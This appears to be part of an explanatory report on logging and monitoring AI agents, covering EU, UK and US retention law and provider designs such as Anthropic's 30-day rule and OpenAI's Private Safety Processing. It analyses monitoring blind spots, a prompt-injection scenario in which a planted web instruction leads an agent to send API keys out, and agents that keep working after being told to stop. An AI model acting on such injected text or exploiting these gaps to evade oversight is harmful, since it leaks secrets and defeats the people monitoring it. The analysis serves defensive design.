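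Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it as its own, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

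These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A flow record would probably not satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act by itself. Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant because it misreads the dates on a CV. The flow record would show that the agent contacted its model at 10:00 and received 6 KB, which wouldn't help anyone find the mistake. In addition, a router makes the flow record, but Article 12 requires the AI system itself to be able to log events.

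For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act specifies that logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. A flow record could supply approximate start and end times but none of the other items.

The EU AI Act doesn't expressly require anyone to save every prompt and response. A hiring agent's log might record the time, the system version, the tool the agent called, the outcome and whether a person overruled it, with a reference to the CV instead of a copy. That might satisfy Article 12 while keeping much less text, though no court has yet settled how much detail the article requires.

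Six months may also be too short in practice. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, by which time a company that kept its logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted them.

### Britain's internet connection records

The closest large-scale precedent for keeping records of connections without their content is the British "internet connection record", which is enriched metadata in the terms used for agents. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval, order a telecommunications company to keep these records for up to 12 months. A record can include the customer's account, the two addresses and ports, the times, the volume of data and the name of the service. It can show that somebody visited `bbc.co.uk`, but not which article they read.

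A small trial by the National Crime Agency and the Home Office used connection records to look for people who had visited websites with illegal images of children. The Home Office reported in 2023 that the trial had identified 120 people of interest, only four of whom the authorities already knew about. This is good evidence that connection records can produce new leads when investigators already know a destination is harmful. It doesn't show how many of the 120 had committed a crime, or how well the records work when investigators don't know which destination to look for.

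The Act's original rules made it difficult to find out from the records who had visited a website unless investigators already knew when the visit took place. Lord Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed the Act in 2023, supported wider use of the records for this kind of search. In 2024, Parliament allowed the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency to search for anyone who used a particular service during a chosen period.

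When a company monitoring agents learns that an address belongs to an attacker, it could search a year of flow records for every agent that had contacted that address. This is probably the best reason to keep flow records longer than content, because the search needs only the source and destination.

Critics of the British system make several objections, some of which apply to agents too:

- **The records are intrusive.** A year of somebody's destinations can reveal their health, politics and sexuality. The government replies that the records leave out content and that the law restricts who can see them. For instance, local councils can't.
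- **They are a target for thieves.** The government requires companies to secure the data, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.
- **They can mislead.** Phones contact many services in the background, so a connection doesn't prove that the owner did anything. With agents this problem is worse, because the agent chooses many of the destinations itself.
- **An earlier attempt failed.** Denmark made internet providers log connections from 2007 to 2014, then abandoned the requirement because the police could hardly use the data.

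The British government answered the Danish comparison by pointing to differences in design. Danish providers could meet their duty by recording only every 500th packet, and they often recorded traffic at a point where many customers shared one address. Sampling at that rate would leave about a 6% chance of recording any part of the 31-packet push to GitHub. The reply is fair, and the same problems would affect any company that keeps sampled records collected outside its address translation for a year. Those records would take up space and create a privacy risk without reliably identifying an agent.

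In 2018, after a challenge by the campaign group Liberty, the High Court found that the retention rules breached EU law because they did not limit access to serious crime investigations or require independent approval beforehand. In response, the government created an independent office to consider most requests. A company could apply the same principle by requiring somebody outside the monitoring team to approve any search for a named developer's records.

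### Metadata and content in US law

US constitutional law has protected metadata much less than content. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police asked a telephone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because callers voluntarily give the numbers to the company.

In *United States v. Forrester* (2007), a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to data very close to a flow record. Investigators had obtained the IP addresses of the websites a suspect visited and the total volume of data sent to or from his account. The court treated these like dialled numbers, but noted that full web addresses might deserve more protection because they identify the pages a person read.

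The Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone from his phone companies without a warrant. The court held, five to four, that they needed one, because such detailed records reveal so much about a person's life and phones produce them automatically.

A similar argument could apply to a year of an agent's destinations, which also accumulate without the user choosing each one. So far, lower courts have mostly refused to extend *Carpenter* to IP addresses. In *United States v. Soybel* (2021), another appeals court held that investigators didn't need a warrant to record the addresses that a suspected hacker's home connection contacted.

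Federal statutes follow the same division. The government needs a court order to record future addressing information with a "pen register", but it only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. To intercept content, it must show probable cause and meet further conditions. Investigators may be able to subpoena flow records that an employer already has.

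These constitutional limits apply to the government, not to private employers. Federal wiretap law restricts private interception of content but generally allows it if one party consents, so companies ask employees to accept monitoring as a condition of using the network. Some states are stricter. In California, people have sued websites under the state's pen-register law for logging visitors' IP addresses, with mixed results, so even records without content may carry legal risk there.

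### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court order also overrides a deletion policy. In 2025, *The New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days. On 13 May, Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve the output logs it would otherwise delete.

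The order covered consumer accounts and many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but a second judge upheld it. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, four and a half months after it began.

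The publishers then sought conversations that OpenAI had kept anyway. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, after removing information that identified users, and the second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names and account details helps, but people often describe their own jobs, illnesses and families in them.

If a company's agent prompts might be evidence in a lawsuit, a court could order the company to keep them, even if it had promised to delete them after 30 days. A court could also order it to keep flow records. If the company had kept only those, the other side would learn that a developer's agent had contacted an insolvency lawyer, but not what the developer had asked.

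## Designs that keep flow records for everything and content for little

A company can keep flow records for every connection and be selective about content by saving it only after an alert, storing only part of it, or restricting who can read it. Nearly all of these designs require access to readable content.

### A rolling buffer that an alert can save

A rolling buffer holds the most recent content and overwrites it unless something suspicious happens. For a fleet of agents, it might work like this:

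1. A decrypting proxy writes the text of every connection to a buffer that covers the last 30 minutes.
2. A separate program checks the flow records for signs of misuse, such as an upload to an unfamiliar destination.
3. When the program raises an alert about an agent, it copies that agent's part of the buffer to permanent storage and records the agent for another hour.
4. New content overwrites everything else.

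Maier, Sommer and colleagues (2008), in *Enriching Network Security Analysis with Time Travel*, built a version of this for ordinary networks. An intrusion detector selected the traffic that their recorder kept permanently.

The buffer restores much of what an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident, and its effect on privacy depends on the false-alarm rate. If the company counts suspicious flows per agent, it gets about three alerts a day and keeps 4.5 of the fleet's 24,000 hours of activity. Alerting on every suspicious flow would produce about 2,000 alerts a day and could keep an eighth of all activity, nearly all of it harmless.

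Timing is a more awkward problem. If the active timeout is 30 minutes, the alert about a long upload may come after the buffer has discarded the content from the minutes before the upload, when the agent may have read a planted instruction.

This matters less with agents than with people, because a request to the model at 11:00 may still include a web page that the agent read at 9:00. Storing complete requests for 30 minutes would take only about 4 GB for the whole fleet. But the buffer would then contain text much older than 30 minutes, so a company that tells its staff it keeps "30 minutes of content" would be misleading them.

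### Keeping the first bytes of every connection

Maier and colleagues extended a recorder called the Time Machine, which Kornexl, Paxson and colleagues (2005) described in *Building a Time Machine for Efficient Recording and Retrieval*. Kornexl and colleagues noticed that a few large connections carry most of the traffic on a busy network, so they recorded only the first N bytes of each connection. This kept small connections whole and preserved the beginnings of large ones. The system held a few minutes of traffic in memory and hours or days on disk, and it helped one of the three test sites analyse a break-in.

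Maier and colleagues reported that the cutoff reduced volume by about 90%, because most of what follows the first 10 to 20 KB of a connection is bulk data. On the 1 Gbit/s link from the earlier storage estimate, that would cut a day's packets from 10.8 TB to about 1.1 TB, so the space for three days of full capture would hold about a month. For the fleet of 1,000 agents, a 15 KB cutoff would store at most 30 GB for 2 million daily connections, compared with 250 GB for full capture.

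The Time Machine's cutoff worked well when most traffic was readable. Maier and colleagues describe security staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of its sites, routinely using bulk recordings to investigate incidents. Today the Time Machine would record mostly ciphertext, so a company that wants readable text has to apply the cutoff at a proxy or on the host.

The cutoff can also remove the important part. The developers warn on Zeek's project page that setting it too low impairs analysis. With a 15 KB cutoff, the 18,940-byte push to GitHub would lose its last 4 KB, which might contain the secrets. An attacker who knows the limit can send 15 KB of harmless data first.

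The Time Machine would keep the wrong part of an agent's traffic to its model. The first 15 KB of each request would repeat the system prompt and the start of the task, while the newest tool results come at the end. The log from the earlier storage estimate, which keeps each part of the text once, would be more useful and also smaller, at about 9 GB a day for the fleet.

### Inspecting content and storing only a verdict

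In this design, software reads each prompt, response or upload while it is in memory, assigns a category and a score, and then discards the text. For the invoice agent's push, the company might keep this line alongside the flow record:

`agent=coding-07 task=INV-2291 dest=github.com verdict=possible-credentials score=0.93 detector=v14`

The verdict distinguishes a routine commit from a file of passwords, even if their flow records are identical. A stolen log of verdicts would also do much less damage than a stolen log of prompts. The verdicts could still embarrass people if the categories included "medical question" or "dispute with employer".

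This design makes verdicts hard to check. Programmers often put fake API keys in their tests, and an analyst who has only the line above can't tell whether these keys were real. The company also can't run a better detector on last month's traffic, because the traffic is gone. Storing a hash of each uploaded file would help a little, since an investigator could check whether a particular file had left the company. But changing one character of the file would defeat the check.

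Zero data retention has usually relied on this kind of inspection. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. These systems can therefore miss misuse spread over many interactions, and this gap became the central issue in the 2026 dispute over retention.

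### Searching encrypted traffic with BlindBox

BlindBox, which Justine Sherry, Chang Lan, Raluca Ada Popa and Sylvia Ratnasamy presented in 2015, lets a device search encrypted traffic for particular strings without decrypting it:

1. An organisation that both sides trust supplies a list of suspicious strings, such as the prefixes of API keys.
2. While the connection opens, the device obtains an encrypted version of each string, made with a key that only the sender and receiver know. It never learns the key.
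3. The sender cuts its text into short pieces, encrypts each piece with the same key, and sends the pieces alongside the normal encrypted traffic.
4. The device compares the encrypted pieces with the encrypted strings. A match reveals that the string is present, but not the text around it.

In one version, a match also gives the device the key to decrypt the whole connection. An agent's traffic would then stay private unless it contained something on the list.

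BlindBox suits AI agents poorly. Both ends of the connection have to run it, so GitHub and every other destination would need to support it. Opening a connection with 3,000 rules took about a minute and a half in the researchers' test. That is tolerable for a connection that lasts all day, but a coding run that opened 40 separate connections would spend about an hour on setup.

BlindBox also assumes that at least one end is honest, because an honest receiver can check that the encrypted pieces match the text. Neither end is honest when a hijacked agent uploads files to its attacker's server. BlindBox looks for specified strings and patterns, so it could also miss the reworded 2 KB contract summary.

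### Storing content apart from telemetry

A company can also keep all the content but store it where few people can reach it. Flow records, timings and error counts go into the everyday monitoring system, and prompts and outputs go into a second store with its own encryption key, access list and retention period. A shared task number links the two. Microsoft added a feature like this to Azure Monitor, its cloud monitoring service, in November 2026.

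An engineer can then diagnose a slow agent without seeing anyone's prompts, and an investigator can request only the content of task `INV-2291`. This design restores more oversight than the others because the content is still available when someone discovers an incident three weeks after it happened.

This design also protects privacy least, because someone with stolen credentials or a suitable court order can get everything in the store. Content can also leak into the everyday system, such as through an error message that quotes the prompt or a log field that holds a full command line. Access rules tend to loosen because the engineers who fix agents often have good reason to ask for the prompts.

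### Why a trigger based on flow records is not enough

A rolling buffer saves content only if something triggers it. If the trigger uses flow records, the buffer will not save content from misuse that looks normal in those records. For example, the routine commit and the leaked passwords were both 40 KB uploads to GitHub, so the buffer would save both or neither.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, the method that used compact flow statistics caught 4 of 20 misuse runs. A buffer triggered by that method would have saved the content of those four and overwritten the other 16. An investigator would need the content of those 16 most, because the flow records gave no warning. A separate content store has a milder form of the same problem, because it keeps the evidence but nobody looks at it without a reason.

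The company could also save some sessions at random. If it saved 1% of them, it would have a 63% chance of keeping at least one of 100 sessions in which somebody misused an agent, but only a 1% chance of keeping the session containing a one-time leak. Somebody would have to read the sample, and almost all of it would be harmless work.

A better trigger would be software that reads the content, as in the verdict design. This works for misuse that is recognisable in a single request. If the misuse is spread over many requests, the software needs to read the earlier ones too, so somebody has to store them.

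### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for prompts and outputs from its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the change affected only organisations with zero data retention, since the company already kept content from its consumer plans. These organisations had to turn on retention to use the new models.

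Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its examples included espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the weaker example. If each failed attempt produced a "blocked" verdict, hundreds from one account would look suspicious even without the text, unless the attacker used many accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports a better example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or security tools in another. Each question is ordinary on its own, so a verdict-only system would probably record two harmless verdicts and discard the evidence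 that connects them.

Anthropic's staff could not read stored conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open one, for example after an automated system flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the content after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, flagged content could be kept for up to two years.

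Many customers still objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including the GDPR. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since it allows retention that a company can justify. But a firm that has promised its clients that no outside company will keep their data can't easily make an exception. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the tests would have exposed its private questions.

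In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. But the company called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI responded on 19 August by previewing Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to find patterns across interactions while keeping its promise of zero data retention. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, *The Wall Street Journal* saw the announcement as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers, and the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks.

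OpenAI describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. An automated system examines related interactions together.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.
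4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may share content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

The system is also meant to detect agents that exceed their instructions, for example by continuing to work after somebody tells them to stop. A flow record might show that an agent was still active at 3 p.m., but not that its user had told it to stop at 2 p.m.

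There are exceptions to the promise that OpenAI's staff won't see content. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. OpenAI's developer documentation adds two broader exceptions, both of which require written notice to the customer:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. It then keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, where people can review it only if the law requires.
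- Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

The second exception is close to Anthropic's June rule, but it applies to specific customers and covers only flagged content. The companies differed less than the August announcement suggested.

Zero retention also does not cover much of what agents do. In the same documentation, OpenAI lists its agents endpoint, which outside software can call to run agents, as ineligible. Its abuse-monitoring logs last 30 days, and the agent's stored state remains until somebody deletes it. When an agent sends data to an outside tool, the tool's owner sets the retention period, so a company with zero retention for its model requests could still leave copies of the same text with several other businesses.

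### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers contributed to the design, including the largest US banks through an industry group. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic had called the 30-day rule essential weeks earlier, so it accepted a temporary loss of monitoring to keep these customers.

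With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the content in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this content for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

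The public beta began in late November, when *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the flag as a "Safety Case" that customers can load into their existing security software. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so an analyst has to look up the conversation in the customer's own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

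| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Anthropic or the cloud provider | customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | the provider, or the customer as an option | customer | customer |
| What reads it routinely | automated systems | automated systems | automated systems |
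| Who reviews flagged content | approved Anthropic reviewers | customer | customer |
| What the provider's staff receive | the flagged content | category and severity | not specified in the announcement |

### What the companies had not explained

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written in early September, points out that in both systems, software that the AI company wrote has to unlock the content before a detector can analyse it, wherever the content is. Customers therefore have to trust that the software sends out only what the company says it does. At the time, neither company had explained how the software would get access, what criteria it would use, or whether anyone independent had audited it. Neither had said whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

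OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. It appears to have produced the paper, since its developer documentation now refers customers to Appendix A, but the documentation gives no publication date. The paper may answer some of these questions for Private Safety Processing.

One possible answer is confidential computing, which runs software in a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read. A related technique, remote attestation, lets the customer check exactly which program is running there before giving it the decryption key. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, discusses both in *Improving Safety with Privacy* as ways to run safety checks without routine human access. Tetali doesn't state in the talk's abstract that Private Safety Processing uses either technique.

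Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Attackers change their methods, so a provider will want to update its detector often. The detector will sometimes be out of date if the customer has to inspect and approve each new version, but approving versions automatically makes the check much less useful.

Some details of Anthropic's system were also unclear. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that customers would still have to keep the data for 30 days, but The Stack reports that they could store it under their own retention policies. In the September announcement, Anthropic mentions a rolling window without giving its length. An endorsement in the announcement refers to agreed conditions under which a person may look at the content, but Anthropic doesn't list them.

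### The customer as reviewer and as suspect

Customers have good reasons to want to review their own alerts. A bank's security team knows whether the bank hired someone to test its defenses, which could look identical to a real attack to an outside reviewer. Some of the text may be legally privileged or restricted, and the customer's staff may already have clearance to read it. If someone is using stolen credentials, the customer is the victim and can cancel them fastest.

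However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank can do this, but a small firm may leave the alerts unread.

A more serious objection is that the customer may be the one misusing the model. Suppose a company uses Claude to break into its competitors' systems, and the automated review flags it. If the flag goes only to the company's security team, the people who receive it may already know about the attack or work for the person who ordered it. They could close the case without anyone outside the company knowing it existed.

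OpenAI's design handles this better in theory, because OpenAI receives the category and severity and can suspend the account without reading the content. But it would have to act on a label alone, and an innocent customer might have to hand over confidential text to clear its name. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement whether it receives a similar signal. Both companies restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which excludes some obvious criminals but does little to prevent misuse by a dishonest department within a respectable company.

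Customer-held storage may also make it harder for Anthropic to correlate activity "across time and accounts", which it said it needed to do. An attacker who steals credentials from five businesses and does a fifth of the work through each would leave evidence in five separate stores, under five sets of keys. Anthropic hasn't explained whether its automated systems can connect them. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which the attacker targeted about 50 organisations and an AI agent kept stolen credentials between sessions, so this kind of attacker is realistic.

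### Whether the dispute shows that metadata is not enough

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards limit who can read content, but both depend on software reading it, so they aren't examples of oversight from metadata. Their marketing emphasises zero retention, but that refers to what the provider keeps. The customer may now have to store conversations that nobody needed to keep under the older arrangement.

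This is fairly strong evidence that model providers can't detect sophisticated misuse from metadata alone. Both companies have much richer metadata than a flow record, including the account, the time and length of each request, and the results of their single-request checks. Their customers were also demanding that they keep less data, which gave them a commercial reason to do so. If metadata had been good enough, they could have met that demand by keeping only metadata.

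Neither company has published how much misuse it catches with stored content or how much it would miss without it. Providers are looking for the misuse that depends most on meaning, such as a plan, spread over several polite questions, to attack a company. Checking whether an employer's agents contacted an unapproved server is much easier, and the dispute doesn't show that the employer needs content to do it.

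### One suspicious session under three designs

Suppose the invoice agent is working on task `INV-2291`. At 10:04 it downloads a documentation page that contains a planted instruction. At 10:12 it reads a local file of API keys, and at 10:14 it sends 40 KB to a server that no agent in the fleet has contacted before. At 10:16 a rule that flags unfamiliar destinations raises an alert.

With only flow records, the company knows which agent and task were involved, when the upload happened and how large it was. It can block the address and search the past year's records for other agents that contacted that address. It doesn't know what the agent sent, so the safe response is to replace every key on the machine. It also can't tell whether the developer, the web page or the agent was responsible.

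A decrypting proxy with a triggered 30-minute buffer would also capture the web page, the planted instruction and the uploaded file. The company could then replace only the stolen keys and clear the developer of suspicion. It would have saved 90 minutes of one agent's content and discarded everyone else's as usual.

With customer-held content, the company has 30 days of conversations between its agents and their models. The conversation for this task would include the page, the command that read the keys and probably the command that uploaded them. Investigators could also search for other agents that had read the same page, including any that had not yet acted on it. The drawback is a store of about 270 GB that contains the conversations of every developer in the company.

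Two small changes to the story produce different results. In the first, the agent pushes the keys to a stranger's repository on GitHub, which is an approved destination. In the second, a malicious software library copies the keys to an unfamiliar server while printing "installed", so the output the model receives shows no sign of the theft.

| | Keys sent to an unfamiliar server | Keys pushed to a stranger's GitHub repository | Keys copied by a malicious library |
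|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records only | alert, contents unknown | no alert | alert, contents unknown |
| Triggered buffer | alert, contents saved | no alert, contents overwritten | alert, contents saved unless the library encrypted them first |
| Customer-held content | theft visible in the conversation | theft visible in the conversation | conversation shows only "installed" |

In the GitHub case, only the design with customer-held content has evidence of the theft, and the company still depends on the automated review to notice it. With the malicious library, flow records show the connection, which doesn't appear in the conversation. A company with both kinds of record but no buffer would know that the library had sent 40 KB to an unknown destination, but not what it had sent, so it would have to replace every key on the machine.
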